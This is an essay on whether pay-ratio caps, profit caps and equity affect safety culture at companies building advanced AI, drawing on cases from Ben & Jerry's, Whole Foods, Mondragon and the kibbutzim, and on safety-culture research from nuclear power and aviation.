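# Pay Compression and Safety Culture in Organizations Building Advanced AI

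## Pay caps, profit caps and safety culture: what the terms mean

Pay compression is a narrow spread of pay within an organization, whether set by rule or by custom. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine whether safety gets attention and resources, and whether people listen to concerns about it, when safety requires giving something up. The two subjects have been studied separately, pay compression mostly in research on wages and safety culture mostly in research on reactors and aircraft. Both are relevant to companies that build advanced AI, which pay many of their staff largely in shares and rely on the same staff to slow down, raise an alarm or leave when the work looks dangerous.

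Limiting what people at a company building advanced AI stand to gain might make the company more careful, because someone who will not get rich from a product launch has one less reason to approve it. But the people the company most needs can usually earn more elsewhere, so a limit may drive away good engineers without making anyone more careful. Both arguments depend on the type of limit, because companies have used several kinds that work quite differently.

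### What each arrangement limits

A pay-ratio cap limits the pay of an organization's highest-paid person to a fixed multiple of what its lowest-paid person earns. A company at its cap can raise pay at the top only if it first raises pay at the bottom or moves its lowest-paid jobs to a contractor. Moving the jobs satisfies the rule but does nothing for the people in them.

Under fixed pay levels, everyone at the same level gets the same offer, without individual negotiation. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses this system. Pay can still rise steeply from one level to the next.

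A profit cap limits the total return an investor or employee can receive from a stake, with any excess going elsewhere, such as to a nonprofit. OpenAI had one from 2019 to 2025. Before its 2025 restructuring, it also gave employees profit participation units (PPUs), claims on future profits, instead of ordinary shares. A profit cap does not limit salaries, and it affects payouts only once the return on a stake reaches the cap.

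Equity means shares, options or similar claims whose value rises and falls with the company's. Ordinary equity does not cap pay or profits. An option, which is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, is also convex, meaning it gains more from good outcomes than it loses from equally bad ones, because the holder can decline to buy.

Personnel managers use "pay compression" in another sense. Miller (2018), in *Address Pay Compression or Risk Employee Flight*, applies it to new hires who earn as much as experienced colleagues in the same job, and to senior staff whose pay advantage has become too small to feel significant. Miller sees it as a problem that drives experienced people away. The complaint is mostly about gaps that closed unintentionally, so it is weak evidence about a company that narrows them on purpose and tells applicants so.

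The American grocery chain Whole Foods deliberately capped pay, but the cap left out most of what one of its chief executives earned. Whole Foods Market's *Form 10-K/A*, a securities filing for fiscal year 2014, reports a limit on cash pay of 19 times the average annual wage of full-time staff; a stricter rule would use the lowest wage. The average was $39,853, so the cap was $757,200, and six top executives each forfeited $389,720 in cash because of it. But the cap excluded shares and options. Walter Robb, one of two chief executives, received grants worth $1.97 million that year, about five times the cash he gave up. His total pay of $2.74 million was 69 times the average wage. The board's compensation committee made the largest of his grants partly to keep the leadership team stable.

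### A seven-to-one company whose shares rise twentyfold

The gap grows much larger when the share price rises sharply. Suppose an AI company caps its highest salary at seven times its lowest. Its lowest-paid employee, an office assistant, earns $100,000 a year, an early engineer earns $300,000, and the chief executive earns $700,000. Each also receives shares at the start, and the share price rises twentyfold over the next four years.

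| | Salary over four years | Shares at the start | Shares after the rise | Total | Multiple of the assistant's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $400,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | 1 |
| Early engineer | $1,200,000 | $500,000 | $10,000,000 | $11,200,000 | 18.7 |
| Chief executive | $2,800,000 | $2,000,000 | $40,000,000 | $42,800,000 | 71.3 |

The company has never broken its rule. The salary ratio is 7 to 1 in every year, while the ratio of total gains is 71 to 1. If k is the multiple by which the shares have risen, the ratio between the chief executive's total and the assistant's, with both in millions of dollars, is

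(2.8 + 2k) / (0.4 + 0.01k)

The ratio is about 12 before any rise (k = 1) and 71 at k = 20. As k grows further, the salaries matter less and the ratio approaches 200, the ratio between the two share grants.

A profit cap limits k. If nobody may receive more than five times the starting value of a stake, k cannot exceed 5 and the ratio of total gains cannot exceed 28. That is well below 71 but still four times the seven-to-one limit that the salary rule seems to set. To hold total gains at seven to one, the company would have to apply the same ratio to the share grants, giving the chief executive $70,000 of shares and the assistant $10,000.

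Fixed pay levels do not close the gap either. Suppose a second engineer, on the same level and salary as the first, joins after the share price rises and also gets shares worth $500,000. If the price then stays flat, she makes $1.7 million in her four years, compared with $11.2 million for her colleague. The difference in joining dates alone creates a gap of 6.6 to 1 within a single level, nearly as wide as the salary gap the cap allows across the company.

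### When shares turn into money

Employees usually come to own granted equity after the day they receive it, through a process called vesting. A cliff is the minimum service required before any of the grant vests. According to Whole Foods Market, Robb's restricted shares from 2014 vested in four equal yearly parts starting one year after the grant, so an ordinary resignation after eleven months would have left him with none of them. An earlier grant of 35,800 shares vested more slowly, with 650 vesting on the second anniversary and the rest between the third and the sixth.

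Even vested shares are hard to turn into cash while a company is private, because they have no public market. A tender offer is an organized sale in which the company's staff can sell shares to investors. Until one takes place, or the company lists on a stock exchange, an employee may own valuable shares and still depend on a salary. A clawback takes back pay or equity that an employee has already received or that has vested. Under Whole Foods Market's narrow 2014 clawback policy, the board could recover executives' excess incentive pay in cash if the company had to restate its accounts.

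### Safety culture, from the reactor to the work team

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but did not settle what it meant. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make it an overriding priority for nuclear safety issues to "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Managers provide a framework of policy, clear responsibilities, money and enough staff to work without undue haste. Individuals respond with a questioning attitude, care and open communication.

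Pay was part of the idea of safety culture from early on. According to the IAEA, reward systems at a well-run plant do not encourage high output at the expense of safety, and incentives depend on safety performance as well as production. The agency asks managers whether people who pass on safety concerns receive rewards and public recognition. It also warns against punishing errors in a way that leads staff to conceal them.

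In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason considered the IAEA's definition a "motherhood" statement because it specifies an ideal but no means of reaching it. He preferred to divide safety culture into four parts that managers could build. In a reporting culture, people report their errors and near misses. They will do that only in a just culture, where they trust that honest mistakes will not be punished and know that recklessness will be. In a flexible culture, control passes to the experts on the spot when pressure rises, whatever their rank. In a learning culture, people draw the right conclusions from the reports and act on them, and Reason expected acting on them to be the hardest part. Together the four make an informed culture, in which those who run a system know its current dangers, and Reason equated this with a safety culture.

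His best evidence comes from NASA's reporting system for American pilots, which protected them from penalties if they reported an inadvertent violation within ten days and removed their names from the reports. Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. But more reporting doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason also cites a Swedish study in which a reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from workers but no significant fall in the accident rate. After a follow-up in which workers learned to recognize critical incidents, injuries were 56 percent less severe, but accidents were just as frequent.

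He also makes the smaller point that rewards change behavior at work when they come soon after it, and that the effect of delayed rewards is doubtful. Shares that pay off years later, at a price that reflects everything the company does, therefore seem unlikely to teach anyone to write more careful risk assessments.

Whether people speak up also depends on their immediate colleagues. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Amy Edmondson (1999) defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. She studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behavior (seeking feedback, discussing errors, experimenting), and teams that showed more of this behavior performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability was not associated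 with learning behavior once she controlled for psychological safety. These findings are correlational, and success may also make people feel safe.

Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness, because close-knit groups can be less willing to disagree. This matters for companies that hope equal pay will produce candor. Equal pay may well make people feel that they are on the same side, which can make it harder for them to object.

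### What an outsider could look for

The IAEA expected every organization to reply that it already did all this, so it added a long list of questions meant to draw out evidence. Several apply to an AI company with little change. One is whether managers use a safety-related delay in starting up a plant to show that safety comes first. The equivalent at an AI company is a delayed model release, and it would help to know how long the delay lasted and what the company lost by waiting. Another is whether staff use the channels for reporting problems and whether managers respond. A rise in reports can reflect more danger or more trust, so managers' responses are probably better evidence than the number of reports.

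Resources are easier to measure. Reason would ask about the safety department's annual budget, its headcount, the number of reporting levels between its head and the chief executive, and whether a job there is considered a good career move or an "oubliette for spent forces". For an AI company, one would also ask about the department's share of computing power. Resignations are visible from outside but hard to interpret. Safety staff may leave in numbers because the company ignored them, but if none leave, it may be only because they can't afford to.

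Written commitments are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the weakest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and eight of them got 10 percent or less for risk culture. Anthropic got 50 percent for mandatory periodic training in information security, and xAI got the same score for a commitment to possibly survey employees about future developments. A company could earn such a score without ever having delayed anything. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of industrial disasters to AI. One hazard it attributes to incentives is that people go through the motions of risk management as an end in itself, with no connection to actually reducing risk.

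### Three channels from pay to safety

Kroll and colleagues argue that incentives undermine safety by shifting effort toward what a product can do and away from assessing its risks, which people see as a source of cost and delay. Their example is Boeing, which suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem of the 737 MAX 8 under business pressure. They also argue that safety belongs to a whole system and that no isolated fix will secure it. A pay cap would be an isolated fix. If it affects safety, it should do so through retention and selection, risk appetite, or employees' willingness to raise concerns (voice).

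Retention and selection concern who leaves and who joins. Whole Foods began with a cap of 8 times average pay and raised it to 10, then 14, then 19. In *Compensation at Whole Foods Market*, chief executive John Mackey (2006) wrote that the only reason for the last increase was that competitors' recruiters had approached every member of the leadership team except him, several times each. His letter mentions no departures, so it is better evidence of what the company feared than of the cap's effects. Unvested equity discourages people from leaving. If the early engineer in the example resigns halfway through her four years, with half her shares vested and the price already up twentyfold, she gives up $5 million, more than sixteen years of salary.

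Selection makes the evidence harder to interpret. A company that pays less than its rivals may attract people who care more about its mission, or people with fewer other offers. If its staff are cautious, they may have been cautious before they joined. In that case, imposing the same pay cap on an existing workforce would do little to make it more cautious.

Risk appetite is how much risk people favor given their stake. Suppose that postponing a release would cut the share price by 5 percent. The early engineer, once all her shares have vested, would lose $500,000, or twenty months' salary. Under a profit cap of five times, she would lose nothing, because her stake reached its limit long ago and the price could fall by three quarters before her payout shrank. Below the limit, the profit cap would leave her incentive unchanged. Equity can also give her a reason for care, since an accident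 that destroyed the company would destroy her $10 million too. But she could lose no more than that, while the harm to people outside the company could be much greater.

Voice is whether people speak up, inside the company or outside it. Edmondson points out that people who admit errors or ask for help may suffer for it if they make a bad impression on whoever decides promotions, raises and project assignments. Fixed pay levels take some of that power away from managers, who have no individual raise to withhold. But managers can still deny someone a promotion to the next level, or dismiss them, in which case they also lose their unvested shares.

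The law protects some people who escalate a warning better than others. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and private companies build most of the large models. It also raises the question of whether protections should cover contractors, who may have less security and no equity to lose. An engineer who has sold $10 million of shares in a tender offer can speak out or resign at far less personal risk than a contractor or a colleague whose shares have not vested.

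## Ben & Jerry's: a seven-to-one pay cap dropped to hire a chief executive

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker in Vermont, introduced one of the best-known pay-ratio caps in American business in 1985, when it barred anyone there from earning more than five times as much as the lowest-paid employee. The company later raised the limit to seven times, and in 1994 the board dropped it to offer a new chief executive more money. Within a week, Kay (1994), in *When the raspberry ripple turned into a rocky road*, called the episode a cautionary tale for idealists in business, arguing that the cap had to go because nobody suitable would run the company at the capped salary. That may be true of this one job, but the episode is weak evidence that caps keep out talent in general, because the company had several other serious problems in 1994 and the board dropped the cap before it had searched for anyone.

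### How the rule began

Jeff Furman, a director and adviser, suggested the idea in 1985. According to Brad Edmondson's *Ice Cream Social* (2014), a history of the company, Furman had read that managers at Mondragon, a group of worker-owned cooperatives in Spain, earned on average no more than three times the lowest pay. Ben Cohen, the co-founder and chief executive, preferred a ratio of five to one. Fred "Chico" Lager, the general manager, hated the plan, mainly because low salaries at the top would make it harder to hire good managers. Cohen owned just under a third of the shares, far more than anyone else, and he overruled Lager.

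Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, had earlier considered selling the company because they feared that businesses exploit their workers. Rourke's *Ben & Jerry's Homemade, Inc.*, a company history, lists the cap among the conditions they set for keeping the company. The cap also gave the highest-paid staff a reason to care about what the lowest-paid earned.

Under the cap, sales grew from $9 million in 1985 to $132 million in 1992, according to Rourke. The company needed more senior staff as it grew, and many came from conventional businesses. It had already loosened the cap once before the crisis of 1994, widening the ratio to seven to one in 1990, according to Entrepreneur's *Ben Cohen & Jerry Greenfield Caring Capitalists*.

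### What counted as pay

The rule compared the top earner's pay with the "salary and benefits" of the lowest-paid employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ben & Jerry's Takes Unconventional Flavor Further With Search for CEO*. The Independent's *How much does he earn* reported that basic pay in 1994 was $20,000 a year plus benefits. Seven times $20,000 is $140,000. In a 1994 interview reprinted on Penn State's course page *Compensation and Benefits*, Greenfield said the top salary was $150,000, up from $100,000 under the old ratio. A seventh of $150,000 is about $21,400, so the company probably counted some benefits.

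Greenfield said that he and Cohen, the two founders, each made $132,500 and that the company's president, Chuck Lacy, earned the maximum. Newspapers at the time put Cohen's salary slightly higher, at $136,000 or $140,000.

Cohen's real wealth was in his shares, which the pay cap did not cover. Brad Edmondson reports that when the Anglo-Dutch company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Cohen received $41 million, Greenfield $9.5 million and Furman about $1 million. According to the Penn State page, Cohen's payout was 1,380 times the lowest annual pay at the company that year. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the growth of a whole business against one year's wages, but even spread over the 22 years since the founding, the $41 million comes to about 63 times that lowest pay per year. Only a limit on the return from a stake, like the profit cap OpenAI had until 2025, would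 have limited his payout.

Cohen's stake also made the cap easier for him to accept than for anyone he might hire. He owned nearly a third of a growing company, so he could take $132,500 a year without much sacrifice. An experienced executive from outside would have had only the salary and whatever shares the board offered, at a time when the share price was falling. The founders' acceptance of the rule is therefore weak evidence that a successor would accept it.

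The cap also did nothing for people outside the company's own payroll. By 1989 Ben & Jerry's had about 300 employees, and several hundred more worked in franchised shops, where the franchise owners set the pay. In Fortune's *What corporate America should do for low wage workers* (2015), the chair of the company's board wrote that some franchise owners still had not adopted a living wage.

### The decision of 1994

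In June 1994 Cohen announced that he would step aside as chief executive and that the board had dropped the cap. Greenfield said the company was "not going to restrict ourselves" in the search, though it expected to pay at the low end of the market rate. According to Kay, the company had a figure of nearly $300,000 in mind.

At a single meeting in May, the board decided both to abandon the ratio and to conduct the search, according to *Yo, I'm Not Your CEO*, a chapter of Brad Edmondson's book. The company therefore never ran a full search under the cap, contrary to a later version of the story, quoted on the Penn State page, in which it abandoned the rule when it could not find anyone to replace Cohen. Kay does report that Cohen had asked around and found no suitable takers at $140,000. Informal inquiries by the departing founder are some evidence that the salary was too low, but much weaker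 evidence than a failed search would be.

The board could in principle have kept the rule and raised pay at the bottom. Paying a chief executive $250,000 under the seven-to-one cap would have required a lowest wage of about $35,700, which was $15,700 more than the basic rate. A raise of that size for all of the roughly 450 employees would have cost about $7 million a year, and the company's profit in 1993 was $7.2 million. The true cost would have been lower, because many employees already earned more than the minimum and would have needed smaller raises, but it is easy to see why a company with falling profits did not try.

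### Whether the cap kept out talent

There is decent evidence that the cap made hiring harder. Lager predicted this in 1985. Two months before the rule ended, Trapp (1994), in *Peace, love and ice cream*, described it as a good motivator for junior employees but a barrier to recruiting top executives. Brad Edmondson writes that the company spent a decade constantly looking for experienced managers who were inspired enough by its practices to accept a substantial pay cut.

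Cohen did not deny that the cap reduced the number of applicants, but he told Trapp that he saw it as "pre-screening", because those who still applied were more likely to share the company's values. The founders said they wanted a leader with "gentleness of spirit". Kay thought that anyone gentle enough to suit them would have settled for Cohen's salary, and that anyone who held out for $300,000 would probably want to change the company. Both men thought that pay affected what kind of person the job attracted, but neither had any data on this.

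The company did hire capable people under the cap. Lacy is the best example. According to *Progressive Sweatshop*, another chapter of the book, he came for an interview in 1987, aged 29, with an MBA from Cornell and a job he found unsatisfying. He liked Vermont and admired the company's courage, and he rose to be its president. A cap is probably less of a hindrance when a company recruits promising young people than when it needs someone who has already run a large business. Ben & Jerry's needed someone with that experience in 1994, and the complaint about the cap is most believable for that job.

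It is much harder to blame the cap for the condition of the business. The share price had fallen by almost half in 18 months. *Ben & Jerry's Posts 1st Quarterly Loss* (Roanoke Times, 1994) reports that software problems had delayed a $35 million plant, and that the company expected to lose between $700,000 and $900,000 in the fourth quarter of 1994, with pint sales down 5 percent on the year before. Cheaper brands were taking customers, and a higher salary limit would not have changed Americans' growing wariness of fat.

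Management had also been poor for years. *Corporate Crunch* (Kiger, 2005) reports that in a 1994 staff survey, 29 percent thought the company was running smoothly, and half thought their supervisors planned well and gave enough feedback. This could support Lager's view, since a company that underpays managers may end up with worse ones, but Brad Edmondson gives another explanation that does not involve pay. Cohen changed his mind without warning and kept intervening in daily business after agreeing to leave it to others, which made planning impossible. The staff had also grown from 18 in 1982 to around 300 in 1989, and the founders were learning finance and law as they went. Cohen told Kay that he was not able to administer an organization of this size.

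### Two chief executives at higher pay

Events after 1994 are a rough test of whether the pay cap was the main problem. If it was, Ben & Jerry's should have found a good leader and recovered once the cap was gone.

The search took seven months. More than 25,000 people entered a contest to explain in 100 words why they should have the job, but the company found Robert Holland, a former McKinsey consultant, through a recruiting firm. The Los Angeles Times' *Cone Head* reported his terms in February 1995 as a salary of at least $250,000, a possible bonus of $125,000 and $180,000 in stock options. The salary alone was 12.5 times the previous year's basic rate, and the salary and full bonus together were nearly 19 times that rate.

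Holland lasted 20 months. Analysts credited him with solving the production problems, and earnings beat Wall Street's expectations for four straight quarters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ben & Jerry's President to Quit After 20 Months in the Position*. He also launched a successful line of sorbets. But he could not stop the loss of customers. In the year to July 1996, the company's ice cream sales fell by 4.1 percent, while those of its main rival, Häagen-Dazs, rose by 3.9 percent. When he left, Holland cited the market and the "predictably tough demands associated with succeeding founders", one of whom, Cohen, was still chairman.

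The Los Angeles Times' *Departing Ben & Jerry's CEO to Get Bonus* lists the terms of his departure as a $100,000 bonus, options on 80,000 shares and his salary until the end of January 1998. The bonus and fifteen months of salary come to about $412,000, or roughly three years of Cohen's pay in the same job.

The next chief executive is better evidence for the cap's critics. Perry Odak, a turnaround specialist, took over in January 1997 and brought the planning that the company had lacked. *The Gulf Was So Wide*, a chapter on Odak's tenure, judges that his plan worked brilliantly for shareholders. By 2000 the chief executive's cash pay, again excluding options, was $504,848, or 17 times the lowest pay. The company probably could not have hired Odak for $150,000.

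The effect on profits is less clear. *Ben & Jerry's Homemade Inc*, a company profile from the late 1990s, reports net income of $3.92 million in 1996 and $3.89 million in 1997, Odak's first year. When Unilever bought the company, sales had reached $237 million but earnings were only $3.4 million, less than half the figure for 1993, the last full year of the cap. A single year's earnings can be low for many reasons, and the owners did well from the $326 million sale. Still, two highly paid chief executives in a row did not restore the profits the company made when pay was capped at $150,000.

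The lowest wage appears to have risen after the company dropped the cap. A ratio of 17 and a top salary of $504,848 imply a lowest wage of about $29,700 in 2000, nearly 50% more than in 1994, though the two figures may not count benefits in the same way. By then the company had adopted a livable-wage policy, which sets starting pay by the local cost of living. This wage floor evidently protected the lowest-paid employees without a limit on top pay, but it did not narrow the gap between the lowest and highest pay.

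### Morale, and the injury rate

Brad Edmondson writes that line workers loved the cap when Cohen announced it. Kroncke and Wyatt say in their 2018 teaching case, *Managing Social Responsibility and Growth at Ben & Jerry's*, that it helped give employees a sense of working as a team. These impressions are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured morale before and after the change. The low marks staff gave their managers in 1994 suggest that people can approve of a pay rule and still think their company is badly run.

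Employees' attachment to the company seems to have lasted after the cap was dropped. In surveys from 1997 and 1998, they saw the company's social mission as a critical part of its success. By 1998 every employee had received stock and options. Kiger reports that in staff surveys, passion for the mission mattered more to employees' engagement than satisfaction with their own jobs, and that voluntary turnover in 2005 was well below the national average of about 15 percent. If employees stayed because of the mission, the cap may have mattered mainly as a sign that the founders were committed to it.

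The founders have said little about losing the rule. When an interviewer raised it in *Ben & Jerry's Radical Ice Cream Dreams*, published in 2020, Cohen compared capitalism to a game of Monopoly, and the interviewer told him that this did not really answer the question. Cohen did express regret that a multinational now owned the company. According to Brad Edmondson, the ratio caused endless arguments inside the company, which he thinks sharpened its social mission. People who argue openly about their bosses' pay may find it easier to argue about other things, although this is a guess.

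The company's physical safety record under the cap is mixed. In the mid-1980s the production lines ran around the clock, employees routinely worked twelve-hour shifts, and accidents were a growing problem. By early 1995 reports of high injury rates had damaged the company's reputation, and it said it was reducing them. But Trapp describes a decision that would be good evidence of a safety culture at any company. Ben & Jerry's stopped making one of its best-known products, a brownie ice cream sandwich, because the repetitive work threatened to injure operators' arms and the company could not find a safer method. Customers protested, and Cohen said continuing was "not an option" until a machine could do the job. The cap was in force during both the accidents and this decision, so it can hardly explain either.

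### Whole Foods and Herman Miller

Ben & Jerry's could have raised its multiple again, as Whole Foods did, instead of dropping the rule. Whole Foods' multiple of 19, applied to the $20,000 basic rate at Ben & Jerry's, would have allowed a top salary of $380,000, just enough to cover Holland's salary and full bonus. The Whole Foods cap survived partly because it excluded shares and so limited little of what executives received.

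Even a cap set at a high multiple may not last, though. Herman Miller, an American furniture maker, gave up a 20-to-1 rule. All three companies changed their limits in executives' favor, and Ben & Jerry's and Whole Foods both said they did so to compete for executives. The most reliable lesson from the corporate cases is probably that a company that sets its own cap can also remove it, and is most likely to do so when it badly wants to hire or keep a particular person.

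### Pay cuts and resignations among California's city managers

Each of these companies is a single case in which much else was changing, so their experience isn't enough to determine how many people leave because of a limit on pay. The economist Alexandre Mas was able to compare many employers in *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (2017). He studied a 2010 order that required California cities to disclose salaries, which the state then put online, after a scandal over very high pay in the small city of Bell. Some cities had already published their salaries, so the order revealed little about them. Mas compared top managers in those cities with top managers in cities whose salaries were newly public.

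In the newly exposed cities, managers' pay fell by about 7 percent relative to the other cities, and their quit rate rose by about 75 percent. If ten in a hundred managers would normally have left in a year, seventeen or eighteen would leave after the cuts. Most of the cuts lowered pay in dollars, which people may resent more than smaller raises.

Mas also tested whether cities were correcting pay that had been too high for the job. Cuts were larger where pay had been high in absolute terms, whether or not the city's measurable characteristics could justify it. Mas concluded that the public's dislike of high pay explained the cuts better than closer scrutiny of value for money did. A city that cuts pay this way has no particular reason to expect that the managers who leave will be the ones it overpaid.

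The 75 percent does not isolate the effect of the pay cut, because disclosure also exposed managers to angry residents, which may have led some to leave, and may have shown other employers what they would have to offer. The result is still much stronger evidence about exit than anything from Ben & Jerry's, and it is more relevant to an AI company that imposes a cap on engineers it has already hired. The California managers had taken their jobs at one salary and then lost part of it, whereas most people under the Ben & Jerry's cap joined after it existed and knew the terms. The AI company's engineers would probably also have more offers from elsewhere than a city manager has.

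## Mondragon and the kibbutzim: equal pay among members and who left

Members of the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain and the kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel, own their organizations together, vote on the rules and chose narrow pay differences for themselves. This makes them a closer comparison for a company whose staff believe in its purpose than California's cities, which cut the pay of managers who had little say. Both kept these pay arrangements for decades but have since loosened them. The kibbutzim also provide good data on who leaves when everyone gets the same, and the most skilled members were the most likely to leave. Those who stayed had a cause to believe in, but they also stood to lose property if they left.

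### How Mondragon's ratio widened

Mondragon dates from 1956. Bloomii's *Mondragon* counts 81 self-governing cooperatives and 70,000 workers in the group. Members govern each cooperative through a general assembly. *Mondragón* (2018), a Spanish account of the group's first six decades, lists among Mondragon's principles that capital is subordinate to labor and that cooperatives should not systematically hire non-members.

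At first nobody in a Mondragon cooperative could earn more than three times the lowest pay, roughly the ratio Jeff Furman had read about before he proposed a cap at Ben & Jerry's. The cooperatives later raised the limit to 4.5 to one to allow for changes in income tax, which presumably took more from the highest earners. In the 1990s, after forming a single corporation, they raised it to six to one, with up to eight to one for a few top jobs. They cited the growing complexity of the business, though they may have meant that managers had to be paid more. Still, the change was more gradual than at Ben & Jerry's, and the cooperatives kept a limit.

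Josu Ugarte, the president of Mondragon International, told Sam Pizzigati, editor of *Too Much*, that no manager could earn more than six times the salary of any worker in the same cooperative. Actual ratios vary. Mondragon University's *Information pay bands* lists professional rates from 1.4 to 4.5, a spread of about 3.2 to one. Eroski (2020) reports that the supermarket chain's spread in 2019 was 8.17 to one within the cooperative and 11.73 to one in its other companies. The average across the group is about five to one. Bloomii, citing an April 2026 study by the International Cooperative Alliance, reports that the widest gap is nine to one, compared with 129 to one in a FTSE 100 company.

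Because of the limit, managers in 1991 earned about 30 percent less than people in comparable jobs at conventional firms in the region, so a manager who moved could expect a raise of about 43 percent. It is hard to establish how many did move. The cooperatives reduce the risk of losing managers by filling senior posts mainly from within, with people who already know the pay terms.

Better data come from records of Uruguay's worker-managed firms from 1997 to 2010. High-ability members were more likely than others to leave. The risk of leaving was lower for founding members and in firms with less compressed pay. High-ability members also quit less often when jobs at conventional firms were less attractive.

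Whole cooperatives can leave Mondragon too. In 2022 the members of two strong ones, the elevator maker Orona and the industrial group Ulma, voted to leave. The group lost an estimated 13 percent of its workforce and 15 percent of its sales. Both cooperatives had been paying 10 percent of their profits into a common fund for struggling ones. Sharing is hardest to sustain among those who pay the most into it, though Orona and Ulma also left because they wanted more independence.

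### Savings that members cannot sell

Each Mondragon member pays in a sum on joining, which the cooperative records in an individual capital account. Each year the cooperative adds part of its profit to the account, or subtracts part of a loss, and pays interest on the balance. The member normally cannot withdraw the balance before leaving or retiring, and cannot sell it to an outsider. The cooperative may spread repayment over several years so that it does not run out of cash if many members leave at once.

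Suppose a member pays €15,000 into her account and the cooperative adds €5,000 a year for twenty years. She then has €115,000 that she can withdraw only by leaving. The account gives her less reason to stay than unvested shares would, because she receives the money when she leaves, though perhaps late or with a deduction.

A Mondragon member's capital account gives her a reason to care whether her cooperative survives, because she cannot sell her stake when she sees trouble coming. When the appliance maker Fagor Electrodomésticos collapsed in 2013, its members lost the capital they had built up. Members with capital at risk should want to hear bad news early, although Fagor failed anyway.

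### Equal sharing on the kibbutz

The first kibbutz, Degania, was founded in 1910. Young immigrants, mostly socialists from eastern Europe, founded most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members turned over everything they earned, including wages from outside jobs, and each received an equal share whatever their work. The kibbutz owned the houses, the factories and the savings. Members could leave at any time but took only a modest sum with them.

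*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) treats equal sharing in the kibbutzim as a form of insurance. The founders were young and had similar prospects, and none of them knew who would be productive and who would fall ill. In the early days, malaria could keep half of a kibbutz from working on a given day. Sharing equally protected all of them against bad luck. But after some years people learn what they can earn, and those who could earn the most outside no longer need the insurance.

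### Who gains by leaving

The problem appears even in a group of three workers. Each brings in as much for the kibbutz as she could earn outside, and the kibbutz divides the total equally.

| | Yearly pay outside | Equal share among three | Gain from leaving | Equal share after the engineer leaves | Gain from leaving then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | $40,000 | $70,000 | −$30,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
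| Mechanic | $60,000 | $70,000 | −$10,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Engineer | $110,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 | | |

Because members receive equal pay whatever their skill, the engineer, who could earn the most outside, gains most by leaving. The mechanic is better off staying until the engineer leaves, but then the share falls to $50,000 and the mechanic has a reason to leave too. Only the cook would then remain. Low earners, by contrast, gain most by joining. A laborer who earns $30,000 outside would gain $30,000 by joining the original three, and would lower everyone else's share by $10,000.

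Now suppose that each worker also values the mission, as if belonging to the kibbutz were worth some extra pay. A worker stays if

share + value of the mission + cost of leaving ≥ pay outside

If leaving costs nothing and the mission is worth at least $40,000 a year to each of them, all three stay. If it is worth between $10,000 and $40,000, the engineer leaves and the other two stay. Below $10,000, the group dissolves. While the engineer is there, only the engineer has to value the mission enough to give up money for it, because the cook and the mechanic gain from sharing anyway.

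An exit cost has the same effect. If leaving means giving up a house and other benefits worth $40,000 a year, all three stay even if none of them cares about the mission. The two can also add up, so a mission worth $25,000 and a house worth $15,000 are together just enough to keep the engineer.

Abramitzky makes the exit cost part of a formal model. Half the members turn out to be high earners, with income H, and half low earners, with income L. Each has put wealth K into the common pool and loses it by leaving. Equal pay can keep everyone if

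K ≥ H − (H + L)/2

To keep its high earners while paying everyone equally, a kibbutz needs wealth per member (K) at least as large as the gap between a high earner's outside income (H) and the average. If H is $110,000 and a low earner's income (L) is $50,000, the average is $80,000 and K must be at least $30,000. If K is only $10,000, the most equal split that keeps high earners pays them the $110,000 they could get outside and pays low earners L + 2K, or $70,000. This narrows the pay gap from $60,000 to $40,000 but doesn't close it. The model therefore predicts that a kibbutz that loses its wealth will have to pay its best earners more or lose them.

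### The debt crisis as a test

In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily to enlarge homes and expand factories, while high inflation made the loans cheap to repay. In 1985 the government introduced a program to stop the inflation. Interest rates rose sharply, repayments were now tied to the price index, and many kibbutzim could not pay their debts. How much each kibbutz lost depended largely on when it had borrowed. Rich kibbutzim had previously helped to cover the debts of poor ones, but new regulation ended this mutual guarantee, and each kibbutz had to rely on its own remaining wealth.

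All kibbutzim still practiced equal sharing between the censuses of 1983 and 1995, so Abramitzky could study who left under it. He used a representative 4 percent sample of Israelis whose records the statistics bureau had linked across the two censuses. Of 1,577 kibbutz members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343 (22 percent) had left by 1995. He found that members with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. Members in high-skill occupations were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in low-skill occupations were over 9 points less likely.

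Ambitious people leave villages everywhere, so to test whether pay played a part in this pattern, Abramitzky (2009), in *The effect of redistribution on migration*, compared kibbutz leavers with people who left other rural places. The kibbutz leavers were more skilled, and in the city they earned more than similar people born there. Abramitzky (2008), in *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, found that even the less educated leavers had abilities that showed up only in their later wages.

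People who joined kibbutzim tended to be lower earners. Only 90 of 16,789 outsiders in the sample moved to a kibbutz, and before moving they had earned about 20 percent less than those who did not. The kibbutzim were by then screening out applicants with little education or skill, so the gap would probably have been wider without screening.

Despite equal sharing, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Jewish Israelis in cities or the countryside in every census from 1961 to 1995. The quality of their work may have been lower, however. In 2005, members of the more equal kibbutzim rated their communities lower on work ethic, though higher on social atmosphere. Students also seem to have responded to the rewards. Abramitzky and Lavy found in *How Responsive is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistribution Policies* that students invested more in education in kibbutzim that had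 dropped equal pay earlier.

### Wealth and ideology

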